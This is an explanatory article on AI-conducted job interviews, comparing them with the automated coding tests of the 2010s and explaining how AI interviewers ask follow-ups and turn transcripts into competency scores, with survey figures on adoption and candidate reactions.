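# AI-conducted job interviews: how they differ from earlier automated screening tests and what candidates can check about them

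## What is an AI-conducted job interview?

In an AI-conducted job interview, software called an AI interviewer asks the candidate questions, aloud or in text, and chooses follow-up questions based on the answers. An AI evaluator does a separate job. It scores interview answers, whether the questions came from a person, an AI interviewer or a web page that records replies to a fixed list. Many products combine the two, and the phrase "AI interview" covers both.

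Hiring usually has four stages: application, screening, interviews and a final decision. Automation is still most common in the early stages. SHRM, the US professional body for human resources staff, examined 138 possible uses of AI for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that employers mostly use it for routine work such as reading resumes, scheduling interviews and placing job ads. Since the mid-2010s, software employers have also used automated coding tests, which score a candidate's program by running it. AI interviewers extend automation to the interview stage, mostly in place of a recruiter's short first call. Roy Maurer writes in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 feature for SHRM, that adoption is strongest in frontline, campus and early-career hiring, where one campaign can bring in hundreds or thousands of applicants. Some employers now use AI interviewers for professional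 jobs too.

### Four arrangements under one name

People use "AI interview" for at least four arrangements, which differ in who asks, who scores and who decides.

| Arrangement | Who asks | Who scores | Who decides who advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scored AI interview | AI interviewer | People, from the recording or transcript | People |
| AI-scored recording | Nobody: the candidate records answers to fixed questions | AI evaluator | A recruiter, or a cut score |
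| Recruiter-reviewed AI interview | AI interviewer | AI evaluator | A recruiter who reads the AI evaluator's report |
| Cut-score AI interview | AI interviewer | AI evaluator | Software, which turns away everyone below a set score |

A candidate can immediately recognize a one-way recorded interview because nothing responds to the answers. The other arrangements can look identical to the candidate, with the same invitation, voice and questions whether a recruiter will listen to the whole recording, skim a report or never open the file.

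The distinction between recruiter review and a cut score is also less firm than it looks in the table. Suppose 400 people finish the interview and the recruiter reads only the 30 highest-scoring reports. The other 370 have in effect been screened out by a cut score, though nobody set one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, has separate labels for systems that leave the final decision to a person and systems that automate an intermediate decision. The distinction is useful because an employer can truthfully report that a person chose the new hire even if software eliminated most of the candidates earlier. Human review can also become less thorough without such a filter. Maurer reports a concern that hiring managers trust AI-written summaries too much and treat them as decisions.

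### The terms for judging a score

The vocabulary for discussing these scores comes from employment testing and is older than AI interviews.

- **Competency:** a named quality that the employer wants the interview to measure. For a junior software developer, one might be problem solving.
- **Rubric:** written grading criteria that describe what each score level on each competency requires. For example, a 5 on problem solving might require the candidate to list the causes they considered and explain how they ruled each one out, and a 2 only a clear description of the problem.
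- **Cut score:** the score below which a candidate does not advance. If it is 3.5, a 3.4 ends the application.
- **Reliability:** how far repeated scoring of the same answer gives the same result. An AI evaluator that gives one transcript a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Tuesday has low reliability.
- **Validity:** how far a score supports the conclusion that the employer draws from it. If developers who scored 5 turn out to be no better at the job than those who scored 2, the score has little validity as a forecast of job performance.

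A score can be reliable and still have little validity. Software that counted the words in each answer would give the same answer the same score every time, but the score would be a poor measure of whether someone can find a bug.

### One applicant, from invitation to shortlist

A computer science graduate and 400 other people apply for a junior developer job at an employer whose recruiters review its AI interviews. The graduate, job and scores are fictional, but the steps follow practices that Maurer describes and that Greenhouse, which sells hiring software and AI interviews, recommends.

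Screening software checks the application against the requirements in the job posting, and the graduate passes. The graduate then gets an email with a link and a deadline, but the email may not mention AI. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), 70% of US candidates evaluated by AI said nobody had clearly told them beforehand that AI would be used, and about one in five found out only after the interview had started.

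The graduate opens the link that evening and talks to a synthetic voice for fifteen minutes. The AI interviewer asks about a bug that took a long time to find. The graduate describes a crash that happened only on some customers' machines, and the software follows up on that answer by asking how they ruled out the other possible causes. Some products do more than follow up. For example, the recruitment company Joveo has one that can rephrase a confusing question, switch languages mid-conversation and explain the position.

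When the conversation ends, the AI evaluator compares the transcript with the rubric and writes a report. It gives the graduate 4 out of 5 for problem solving and 3 for communication, and quotes a few lines of the transcript as support. It does the same for everyone else who finished the interview, and the system ranks the candidates by total score, with the graduate in 22nd place.

The next morning, a recruiter opens the list. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), Greenhouse urges employers to add a "human review checkpoint" at this stage, so that a recruiter reviews the AI's scores before anyone advances or is rejected. This recruiter reads the report, plays back the answer about the crash, decides that a 3 for communication is too low, and puts the graduate on a shortlist of ten who will meet the engineering team.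 If the employer had used a cut score that only the top twenty cleared, the graduate would have been rejected without anyone hearing the answer.

Candidates who aren't shortlisted may never be told. Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026), which gives fuller results from the same survey, reports that 51% of US candidates who had completed an AI interview had received no outcome (38% never heard back and 13% were still waiting). Fortune (2026) pointed out that Greenhouse offered no comparison with human interviewers, who also fail to reply to applicants.

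### How many employers use them?

Published figures for AI use in hiring range from about a tenth of companies to four-fifths, largely because the surveys count different things. The highest figures include any use of AI in hiring. Resume Genius, a resume-writing service, polled 1,000 US hiring managers for its 2026 report, and 79% said their companies use AI in the process, according to Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. The CIPD, the British professional body for HR, puts the share of organizations using AI in recruitment at 44%, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026). SHRM's figure, from December 2025, is 27%. (SHRM gives its sample as 1,908 HR professionals in one place and 1,722 in another.) An employer that only uses a chatbot to draft job ads could count toward any of these totals, so they don't show how many employers use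 AI to conduct interviews.

The newest figures on AI interviews specifically come from a Greenhouse survey, which Human Resources Director reported on November 19, 2026. Greenhouse polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in Australia, Germany, Ireland, the UK and the US. It found that 52% of employers already use structured AI interviews, and 73% either use them or plan to within a year. Because the survey polled individuals, a large employer may be counted more than once.

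In August 2025, Resume.org, a resume-building site, surveyed 1,399 US workers who knew their company's hiring practices. The results imply a much lower figure, about one company in ten. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* reports that 57% of companies used AI in hiring, 34% of those used it for interviews, and half of that group let AI conduct the interview (0.57 × 0.34 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10).

Fifteen months of growth must explain part of the gap between a tenth and a half, but probably not all of it. Four months after Resume.org's survey, SHRM found that only 27% of organizations used any AI in recruiting. AI use also varies with company size. In SHRM's data, 60% of organizations with at least 5,000 employees used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. A poll of recruiters likely overrepresents employers big enough to have recruiters. AI interviews now look common among those employers.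 The share of all employers using them is probably well under half, but these surveys don't show how far under.

Surveys of job seekers measure something different from surveys of employers, since one large employer can put thousands of people through the same interview. Greenhouse surveyed 2,832 active job seekers in the same five countries and found that 48% had taken an AI-led interview in the past year, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). That figure includes recorded interviews that AI scored but did not conduct. The 63% in the title of Greenhouse's May release is based on 1,200 US job seekers only.

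### Why employers adopted them, and why many candidates object

Employers turned to AI interviewers mainly because they had more applications than recruiters could handle. Greenhouse (2026) puts applications 129% above their 2023 level, while open roles have stayed roughly flat, and an August headline in Fortune (2026) reported 2,539 applicants for every 10 jobs. AI helps candidates apply to more jobs and makes their applications harder to tell apart. HireVue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* found that 71% of candidates use AI to write resumes. Because resumes are less informative, employers want to hear from more candidates, but recruiters lack the time. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, says that only three in 100 applications reach an interview.

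Greenhouse and HireVue both sell interviewing software. SHRM's surveys give a more mixed picture, with a surge of applications in some parts of the labor market but not others. In SHRM's *2026 Recruiting Executives: Priorities and Perspectives*, 28% of recruiting executives named the growing time spent filtering out irrelevant applications as a challenge, while 49% named a lack of qualified candidates. HR professionals who answered SHRM's *2026 Talent Trends* survey listed low applicant numbers among their biggest difficulties.

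Candidates' objections are often about how the process treats them. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) sorted 18,285 Reddit posts, comments and replies about asynchronous AI interviews, which candidates complete without a live interviewer. Perceived disrespect was the largest theme, at about a quarter of the entries, while about one in seven expressed acceptance. Half of the disrespect entries came from two forums where people go to complain, r/antiwork and r/recruitinghell, so the proportions do not apply to candidates in general. The study also included interviews with 17 people. Across both sources, applicants who were used to chatbots expected a real exchange and found the interview rigid and impersonal, and neurodivergent applicants described feeling excluded.

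In polls, more people say they are uneasy about AI interviews than say they would refuse one. The Global Recruiter reports a poll by the careers firm Careerminds in which 69% of 1,000 UK workers were "uneasy" about a first interview run by AI. That total is made up of 33.4% who would go ahead but feel uncomfortable, 24.5% who said their answer would depend on the role or the salary, and 11.2% who would withdraw. People who have been through an AI interview are fairly positive about it. In the October survey that Human Resources Director covered, between 68% and 71% said the format they had used let them show their skills well, compared with 76% for their most recent human interview. When Greenhouse asked what would make people more willing to take an AI interview, 49% chose human review of their responses and 40% chose an explanation of how the employer would evaluate them.

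## How did the automated coding tests of the mid-2010s score candidates?

An automated coding test runs the candidate's program on a series of test cases, each made up of an input and its required output. It awards points for each case in which the program produces the required output within a time limit. Scoring doesn't require anyone to read the code or hear the candidate explain it.

### From programming contests to job applications

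Employers took up these tests because they had more applicants than their staff could interview, and they later took up AI interviewers for much the same reason. *Codility. Application of Olympiad-Style Code Assessment to Pre-Hire Screening of Programmers* (Jakacki, Kubica and Waleń, 2011) traces Codility's test back to Exoweb, an outsourcing company in Beijing. In 2005 Exoweb had no more than ten developers and a new contract that called for ten more. Every hire had to pass three interviews with senior engineers, and only three engineers could conduct them. About one applicant in 50 got a job, and interviews took roughly 100 minutes per applicant, so each hire required about 80 hours of senior engineers' time.

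Exoweb's interviewers noticed that many candidates failed because they couldn't write code without bugs, so the company began giving everyone a written programming test before the interviews. It soon moved the test to a computer and built an automatic checker like those used at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Office staff with no engineering training could run it. The test screened out about nine applicants in ten, and senior engineers' time per hire fell from 80 hours to 12. Exoweb used the process for 30 months on some 2,500 applicants, and in 2008 Codility started selling the idea as an online service.

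Codility's founders had won medals at the Olympiad, but they designed their hiring test to remove people who couldn't program well enough, rather than to find the best programmers as a contest does. They set much easier tasks than a contest would and expected a competent programmer to score close to 100%. They also worried more about rejecting good programmers than about passing weak ones. They estimated that, in a campaign to hire ten people, wrongly passing one extra candidate for every ten who pass would add five interviews, while wrongly rejecting one good programmer in ten would mean finding more than 50 new applicants.

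HackerRank, founded in 2011 as InterviewStreet, sold tests of this kind to a much larger market. Kokalitcheva (2015) reported in *Why your next job search may involve solving online puzzles* that more than a million developers had completed its challenges, up from 100,000 a year earlier, and that over 1,200 employers used it. HackerRank ranked developers against each other and showed employers the top performers. Its chief executive, Vivek Ravisankar, presented this as a chance for people without prestigious degrees. A recruiting director at the software company VMware told Business Today (2016) that HackerRank had cut screening time by 75%.

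People now call short algorithm puzzles "LeetCode-style", whichever company runs the test, after LeetCode, a site where millions of job candidates have practiced. Tang (2024), in *AI cannot replace software engineers*, describes founding the site in 2011 after failing interviews at several top technology companies.

CodeSignal began in 2014 as CodeFights, a site where developers raced to fix code in three-minute contests, according to ERE's *CodeFights Changes Name to CodeSignal, Adds Scoring System for Developers* (2018). When it changed its name, the company introduced a Coding Score from 300 to 850, modeled on credit scores (CodeSignal, 2018). A machine-learning algorithm computed the score from 30 to 60 minutes of coding data, so not every coding score of the decade was a simple sum of points. The company later moved to a standard test, for which *General Coding Skills Evaluation Framework*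 (Sahakyan and Sloyan, 2019) specifies four questions of increasing difficulty, to be solved in 70 minutes.

### From a submitted program to a score

One of Codility's early tasks shows how the scoring works. The candidate writes a program that receives a list of numbers and finds a position where the numbers before it and the numbers after it have the same sum. In the list −7, 1, 5, 2, −4, 3, 0, the 2 is in such a position because the three numbers on each side add up to −1.

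The software first compiles the program, which means translating it into a form the computer can run. If this fails, the program can't be tested. iMocha, another test vendor, tells candidates that it then records a compilation error and runs no test cases. At Codility, candidates could compile their work and try it on a simple example as often as they liked before submitting, so that a misspelled function name didn't ruin an otherwise good answer.

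If a program compiles, the system runs it against test cases. Candidates can see a few samples, which usually carry no points, as HackerEarth's *Evaluating programming questions* explains. The points come from hidden test cases, because candidates who could see them all could write a program that just printed the expected answers. Hidden cases also include unusual inputs that a careless programmer forgets, such as an empty list. The output must match the expected answer exactly, and iMocha warns that an extra space can fail a test case.

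Some hidden cases use very large inputs to test speed. The obvious solution to Codility's task adds up all the other numbers at each position, which takes about 10 billion additions for a list of 100,000 numbers. A better program keeps a running total and needs only a few hundred thousand. On a computer that does 100 million additions a second, the obvious program takes 100 seconds and the better one takes a few thousandths of a second, so only the better one would finish within a two-second time limit.

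Codility timed its own model solutions to set a separate time limit for each programming language, because the same method runs faster in some languages than in others. Employers sometimes warned candidates about their code's speed. Goldman Sachs, for example, tells applicants taking its HackerRank test that only efficient solutions get full credit.

The software then adds up the points. According to HackerRank's *Defining Test Cases for Coding Questions*, the score for a question is the total points for the test cases the program passed, and the company advises employers to give harder cases more points. Codility reports correctness and performance separately for each task and combines them into an overall score. Since 2023, CodeSignal has given base points for each question solved and a bonus for solving everything in a module (a group of one or more questions), with larger bonuses for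 modules that are harder and better at distinguishing strong candidates from weak ones. Its scores now run from 200 to 600.

The employer sets the passing score, or cut score. CodeSignal's *Understanding Cut Scores in Pre-Hire Assessments* (2024) estimates that a candidate who solves the first two of the four questions will score 396, and says most technology companies need only the skills this shows. Solving the first three gives about 496, and solving the first, second and fourth gives about 500. An employer that chose 500 because it is a round number would therefore pass only the second of these candidates, though both solved three questions. The guide recommends starting with a low cut score. A higher one is more likely to cause adverse impact, which is a markedly lower selection rate for one group of applicants than for another.

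Candidates who passed usually moved on to another stage of the hiring process. At Goldman Sachs, applicants who do well on the coding test may go on to a one-way recorded interview and then meet three or four engineers.

### A worked example

A fictional candidate takes a test with four tasks. Each task has ten hidden test cases worth ten points each, and the cut score is 65%. Task 3 is the Codility task above, and its test cases are six short lists and four lists of 100,000 numbers.

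| Task | What the candidate submits | Test cases passed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A correct, fast program | 10 of 10 | 100 |
| 2 | A program that is correct except when the list is empty | 9 of 10 | 90 |
| 3 | A correct program that is too slow for long lists | 6 of 10 | 60 |
| 4 | An unfinished program that does not compile | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 25 of 40 | 250 of 400 (62.5%) |

The candidate misses the cut score. The program for task 3 would eventually give the right answer for every list, but it runs out of time on the four long ones. A faster version would have earned 40 more points, raising the total to a passing 72.5%.

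The total also depends on how the employer or vendor set up the scoring. If each long list in task 3 were worth 16 points and each short list 6, the slow program would earn 36 points instead of 60, and the total would fall to 56.5%. Some programming contests use all-or-nothing scoring, in which a program that fails any test case earns no points. Under that rule, the candidate would earn only the 100 points from task 1, or 25%.

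All-or-nothing scoring can penalize small mistakes heavily. Wyrich, Graziotin and Wagner (2019), in *A theory on individual characteristics of successful coding challenge solvers*, used it to score 32 software engineering students on three coding challenges. Seven students came close to solving the second challenge but wrote the wrong condition for ending a loop. They received zero, the same as students who had no idea how to start.

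Whichever scoring rule the employer picks, running the same four programs again gives the same result. The programs return the same outputs for the same inputs, and the point values don't change. The scoring is therefore highly reliable. There are a few exceptions:

- **Time limits.** A program that needs 1.99 seconds on a quiet server might need 2.01 on a busy one and fail a test case that it passed before. This affects only programs close to the limit. The slow program in the example misses it by more than a minute and a half.
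- **Changing test cases.** Codility generated its test cases by program instead of storing a fixed list. Different random numbers could therefore produce different tests, and Jakacki and colleagues mention running every check in the same controlled environment to limit such discrepancies.
- **Manual edits.** Codility lets employers change a task score by hand if they think that the automatic score doesn't reflect the quality of the solution.
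- **Suspected cheating.** Codility's reports include a similarity check for copied code. CodeSignal reviews each session before it certifies the result, but according to CodeSignal's *Pre Screen Datasheet* the decision doesn't change the score. A candidate whose result CodeSignal can't verify may retake the test after a waiting period.

Even when a test scores programs reliably, the same person may get very different scores on different tasks. In Codility's 2011 data, 48% of candidates got a perfect score on one task, and 1.15% did on another. Vendors dealt with this in different ways. iMocha typically uses the same test cases for everyone who gets a particular question, while CodeSignal writes many versions of each question to the same specification.

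### What candidates could see

During the test, candidates could see the task, the time remaining and the sample test cases, but generally not the hidden cases, how many points each was worth or what score the employer required. Employers using the same question could also assign different points. L&T EduTech's *Coding Process*, for example, recommends at least 15 test cases per question, including three visible ones worth no points, but lets recruiters change the points.

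Many candidates never learned their result. HackerRank's *Coding Challenges FAQs* says that HackerRank does not display results for company-sponsored challenges and that the sponsor will contact participants itself. A Codility report, by contrast, shows the employer a program's expected and actual output, along with a timeline of when the candidate typed, pasted in text or left the editor.

CodeSignal was more open. Candidates receive their score and feedback on particular skills, and Sahakyan and Sloyan published the specification for each question, with examples and solutions. HackerRank says it hopes to move away from hidden test cases so that candidates can find their mistakes more easily.

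The test cases were hidden, but the task stated what a correct program had to do, so candidates could make up inputs, work out the right answers and check whether their program produced them quickly. Codility added a feature for this, and Goldman Sachs advises applicants to test their code "early and often" on inputs of their own. Candidates could therefore know most of the criteria, but not the exact points or the cut score.

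### What the scores measured

General research on hiring offers some support for tests that resemble the job. A 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter covered many occupations, and the NSW Public Service Commission's *Predictive validity of assessment methods* reproduces its figures. Work sample tests, in which applicants do a piece of the job, had a correlation of 0.54 with job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Years of job experience had a correlation of 0.18. Later research by Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimates for many selection methods, according to *Decision Traces* (2026). Critics of coding tests also dispute that a short algorithm puzzle is a sample of a software developer's work.

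Exoweb's figures give some direct evidence that its test rejected few people whom its interviewers would have hired. Before the company introduced the test, about one applicant in 50 got a job. Afterward, one in ten passed the test and one in five of those passed the interviews, which is again one in 50. This comparison assumes that the applicants and the interviewers' standards stayed about the same. It also shows only that the test agreed with the interviewers, who may have been wrong about who would do the job well. CodeSignal's 2018 announcement has the same limitation, since it presented the Coding Score as a predictor of performance in technical interviews.

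Other studies suggest that the puzzles more closely measure success in a computer science course. Among the 18 students in Wyrich and colleagues' study who had a grade in data structures and algorithms, better grades correlated with higher challenge scores, at about 0.56. Challenge scores had a correlation of 0.42 with years of programming experience, but only about 0.20 with experience working at a software company. The sample is small, and nobody measured how the students later did at work.

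Hidellaarachchi, Baltes and Grundy (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Capability and Personality Influence Problem Solving*, gave nine interview-style questions to 40 software practitioners and 40 students. The students averaged 5.23 correct answers and the practitioners 3.75. If the questions mainly measured professional skill, the practitioners should have scored higher. But participants chose answers about short pieces of code and logic puzzles, with no time limit on those questions, and wrote no programs, so this was not quite a coding test. The practitioners also included managers and testers, some of whom may rarely write code.

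Vendors recommend that employers collect their own evidence. CodeSignal says it validates its tests against job performance, and it offers to study the relationship for individual customers. Codility's *Guide to Validation* says an employer's best legal defense is a local study showing that the test suits the particular job.

The first of three common objections to these tests concerns practice. *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (Brown and Vaishampayan, 2025) reviews research in which developers complain that candidates study puzzles instead of learning to build software, and that people with more free time have an advantage. CodeSignal tries to limit the effect of practice by changing its questions and leaving out brain teasers and specialized algorithms. In Wyrich and colleagues' study, recent practice was only weakly related to scores, and the top scorer had done no coding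 challenges in the past year. But 21 of the 32 students hadn't practiced in that time, so the study can't show how months of preparation would affect scores.

Stress is a more serious problem for live interviews than for online tests. NC State's *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills* describes an experiment in which 48 computer science students solved a problem on a whiteboard, half of them alone and half in front of an interviewer while explaining their thinking aloud. Being watched cut performance by more than half. This result favors automated coding tests, which candidates usually take alone. The time limit can still cause stress. Sahakyan and Sloyan expect CodeSignal's four questions to take 10, 15, 20 and 30 minutes, a total of five minutes more than the test allows. They argue that speed helps distinguish skill levels and that the limit leaves less time to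 search for answers online.

Critics also say that the puzzles have little to do with the job. Brown and Vaishampayan retell the story of Max Howell, who created Homebrew, a tool that most of Google's engineers used, but didn't get a job at Google after failing to solve a puzzle on a whiteboard. Tang, who acknowledges a financial interest as LeetCode's founder, replies that engineers need algorithms the way architects need physics. Exoweb argued more modestly that someone who can't write a short correct program will probably struggle as a programmer. That is a good reason to reject people who fail an easy test, but a much weaker one for preferring a candidate who scored 95% over one who scored 85%, as ranking by score does.

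Candidates were less hostile to the tests than critics were. In Codility's *Candidate Behavior Report* (2019), 79% of those who gave feedback felt that the test evaluated their technical skills fairly, although the average test score was only 52%. The survey was optional and Codility ran it itself, so the true figure may be lower.

### After language models could solve the puzzles

Once chatbots could write code, a correct program no longer showed that the candidate knew how to write one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring*, published about two years after ChatGPT's release, describes an experiment by the practice-interview company interviewing.io, which told candidates to use ChatGPT in 32 live audio interviews without the interviewers' knowledge. None of the interviewers reported noticing. ChatGPT use is even easier to hide in an online test taken at home, unless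 the employer monitors the session.

Tools for catching copied answers also became less useful. Codility's similarity check had found suspected plagiarism in 2% to 4% of sessions between 2016 and 2018, but a chatbot can write a new version of the same solution each time, so there may be no matching code to find. Woven, a technical assessment company, told The Pragmatic Engineer that it catches between 7% and 25% of candidates using AI on tests that ban it, and gives them zero points. It believes it misses others.

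Employers were slow to change their tests. Fewer than 5% of Woven's customers allowed AI at the time. In a survey of 27 recruiters for *The Impact of Generative AI-Powered Code Generation Tools on Software Engineer Hiring* (2024), 17 said they had not changed how they judged coding skills and four said they had. Other employers asked vendors to monitor candidates' screens, cameras and microphones, or went back to interviewing in person, which takes up engineers' time that the tests were meant to save.

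By 2026, some tests could no longer rank the top candidates because too many got full marks. Khimani (2026), in *LeetCode Is Dying, But What Will Come Next*, reports that managers were seeing perfect scores from 40% to 50% of candidates. In Codility's 2011 data, only 6.9% of paid tests ended in a perfect score. The two figures come from different tests and applicants, and Khimani sells a replacement for LeetCode-style interviews.

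The scoring method is still in use. Codility's *Inspect the methodology behind your assessment results* says that coding tasks still run against test cases and that "no AI model grades the response." A program rerun today would get the same score as it would have in 2015, but the score's value to employers as evidence about the person who submitted the program has changed.

Khimani's alternative is a simulated piece of work lasting 30 to 90 minutes, with AI allowed. The candidate might get an unfamiliar program with an undocumented bug and have to find the cause, fix it and explain the fix, answering follow-up questions along the way. Khimani says that scores from this format predict job performance better than employers are used to, but gives no figures. The scores are also harder to check than the older ones. Test cases can confirm that the bug is gone, but a person or an AI evaluator has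 to score the candidate's judgment, communication and skill at directing AI, based on what the candidate did and said.

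## How does an AI interviewer turn a conversation into a score?

An automated coding test compares what a program printed with what it should have printed. A question such as "Tell me about a bug that took you a long time to find" has no set answer to compare against. To score the response, an AI interviewer turns speech into text, picks any follow-up questions, assigns a level on each competency and combines the levels into one score. At each step, the vendor or the employer has made a choice that can change which candidates advance.

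Products handle these steps very differently. Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, told SHRM that AI interviewers look similar from a distance but are "fundamentally different products."

### Scores learned from human ratings

One approach is to use a trained scoring model, which is fitted to a large number of interviews that people have already rated and then predicts the rating of a new one. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) used a commercial model of this kind to score more than 1,000 applicants for technology jobs, but they don't name the vendor. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* describes a very similar system and gives some details that the paper leaves out.

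Most applicants answered five questions in a one-way recorded interview, while a few answered the same questions on a video call with a person who had to follow the script. In the recorded version, applicants had a minute to practice each question and up to two minutes to answer it. For programmers, each question covered one competency (drive, adaptability, dependability, composure or problem solving), and the AI evaluator also scored every answer for communication.

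The AI evaluator scores an answer using only its transcript. HireVue uses a transcription service called Rev.ai, which on average gets fewer than 10% of words wrong in American English. Human transcribers get about 5% to 10% wrong. At a 10% error rate, a two-minute answer spoken at 150 words a minute would have 30 wrong words. Most will be harmless, but a missing "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. If the software can't detect enough speech, because the candidate said little or the microphone failed, HireVue sends the answer to a person instead of scoring it.

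A language model then converts the transcript into a list of numbers. Both systems use a version of RoBERTa, a Facebook model that learned English by predicting hidden words in a large collection of documents. The vendors trained it further on interview transcripts. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, even when candidates use different words. HireVue's list has 768 numbers, and the company has built 19 versions of the model, one for each competency it measures. The vendor that Avery and colleagues studied also uses a simpler method, a "bag of words", which records which words appear in an answer and ignores grammar and order.

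The last step is a weighted sum:

predicted rating = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is one of the numbers from the language model, or a 1 or 0 for whether a particular word appears. Each w is a weight, and b is a starting value. Suppose that in a teamwork model b is 2.4, the word "team" has a weight of 0.3, and everything else in the answer adds up to 0.5. A candidate who says "team" gets 3.2, and one who gives an otherwise identical answer without the word gets 2.9. (These numbers are invented, but the vendor does report that "team" raises the teamwork score.)

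The weights come from more than 125,000 interviews. Two or three experts rated each answer on a five-level scale from novice to expert, and ridge regression was used to find weights that bring the model's predictions close to those ratings. This method also penalizes large weights, which makes the model less likely to pick up quirks of the interviews it learned from. HireVue now uses a variant that also penalizes score differences between demographic groups.

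The experts used a rubric, but the model uses only the weights that best reproduce their ratings. HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between its models' scores and the experts' ratings, so the scores account for a little under half of the variation in the ratings. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the scores match the experts' ratings. Avery and colleagues followed applicants for a year to see whether the scores predict later success.

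HireVue can partly explain an individual score by deleting one sentence or phrase at a time and measuring how much the score changes. In its adaptability model, "handle change very easily" was one of the important phrases. HireVue cites results like this as evidence that its models agree with the rubric. But the phrase is only a candidate's claim about themselves, and a good interviewer would want an example.

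The vendor in Avery and colleagues' study averages the competency scores into a final score from 0 to 5, but the paper's description fits two ways of calculating that average. Suppose a programmer gets 2 for communication on all five questions and 4 for each of the other five competencies. Averaging all ten ratings gives 3.0, because half of them are for communication. Averaging the communication ratings first, and then averaging the six competencies, gives 3.67. With a cut score of 3.5, the programmer would fail under the first method and pass under the second.

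HireVue lets employers give some competencies more weight than others. It also recommends showing results as tiers, such as top, middle and bottom, instead of numeric scores. HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022) started the top tier at 67% and suggested that recruiters advance those candidates. Recruiters were to watch the interviews of people in the middle tier before deciding. They needed to watch the interviews of people at 33% or below only if there weren't enough other candidates. The employer made the final decision, but a low score could work like a cut score, ruling people out before anyone watched their interviews.

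### Scores from written instructions

A trained scoring model needs thousands of rated answers for each competency. Prompted scoring doesn't, because a general-purpose language model rates the transcript by following written instructions. An employer can therefore set up an interview for a new job from little more than the job description.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI interviewer from micro1, an online recruitment platform. The software uses the job description to produce a list of skills and an interview plan. The candidate then talks with the AI interviewer for 30 to 40 minutes and, for technical jobs, completes a short coding task. A language model uses the transcript and the result of any coding task to rate the candidate on each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior.

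The recruiter gets a report with these levels, a composite score from 0 to 100, and a proctoring score, which comes from an automated check on the conditions under which the candidate took the interview. The report also links to the video and the full transcript, but recruiters usually don't open them.

The method for combining the levels into a composite is a trade secret. Aka and colleagues had no access to that method or to the prompts, although two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1. If a candidate is Senior in JavaScript, Junior in CSS and Not Familiar with React, the composite depends heavily on how much React counts, which someone who sees only the report can't work out. With an automated coding test, by contrast, anyone who has the test cases and their point values can recalculate the total.

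An independent expert scored 60 of the recorded interviews and agreed with the AI evaluator on 96.1% of the skills. But the expert judged only whether the candidate had shown any proficiency in each skill. The comparison didn't test whether the evaluator can tell Junior from Mid-level, which is harder.

Some vendors use general-purpose models, but not to set the score. HireVue's Interview Insights uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to summarize interviews and pick out behaviors listed in the company's rating scales (HireVue, 2025). In its guide for employers, HireVue classes this as an assistive feature that doesn't generate selection scores.

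### How the software chooses follow-up questions

In a one-way recorded interview, nobody helps a candidate who misunderstands a question or forgets the most impressive part of a story, but an AI interviewer can ask for the missing part. micro1's system starts with one question for each skill, then generates follow-ups during the conversation to assess the candidate's understanding of the subject, practical experience with it and approach to problems.

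The drawback of follow-up questions is that candidates no longer take quite the same test. A coding test runs every program on the same inputs, but an AI interviewer may give one candidate three chances to mention something the rubric rewards and another only one, because that candidate's first answer sounded complete.

Human interviewers also vary, apparently more than AI ones. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 70,000 applicants for real jobs were randomly assigned to a human recruiter or an AI interviewer. In the transcripts, the AI interviews were more structured and consistent than the human ones while still responding to what each applicant said. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews, so the experiment provides evidence about how well software asks questions but not about how well it scores the answers.

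Commercial vendors reveal little about how their software chooses its next question. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) presents a research system whose workings anyone can inspect. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-5 interviews the candidate, and another, called the judge, updates its assessment after every answer.

The rubric is a grid with one row for each competency and one column for each level:

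R = [r(d, l)], with d = 1, …, D and l = 1, …, L

Here D is the number of competencies, L is the number of levels, and each r(d, l) is a written description of a person at level l on competency d. For example, the description for the lowest level of autonomy begins "relies on others when problems are encountered". Each description must be specific enough for evidence to contradict it, and its details must be consistent with one another as a description of one person.

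For every competency, the judge keeps a probability for each level instead of picking one straight away. Stuart and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief. With three levels, each starts at one third. The judge adjusts the probabilities based on the resume, then again after each answer. The invented figures below show how the probabilities for autonomy change for a candidate who describes clearing up a vague request and then fixing a failed system without help.

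| Belief about autonomy | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After the resume | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After the answer | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

To measure how much an answer changed the belief, the researchers add up the changes, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total. In this example, the result is (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.25. They then average over all the competencies. If the rubric has six competencies and the answer changed the belief about only this one, the average change is 0.25 ÷ 6, or about 0.04.

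The interviewer tries to ask questions that will make the judge more certain. After this answer, "low" looks unlikely, but "medium" and "high" are equally likely. To help distinguish between those two, the interviewer might next ask about a problem that nobody else at the company knew how to solve.

Stuart and colleagues found that showing the interviewer the judge's probabilities made little difference, so their final system gives the interviewer the rubric and the resume but not the probabilities. The rubric mattered more, since interviewers that couldn't see it asked questions that changed the judge's probabilities less.

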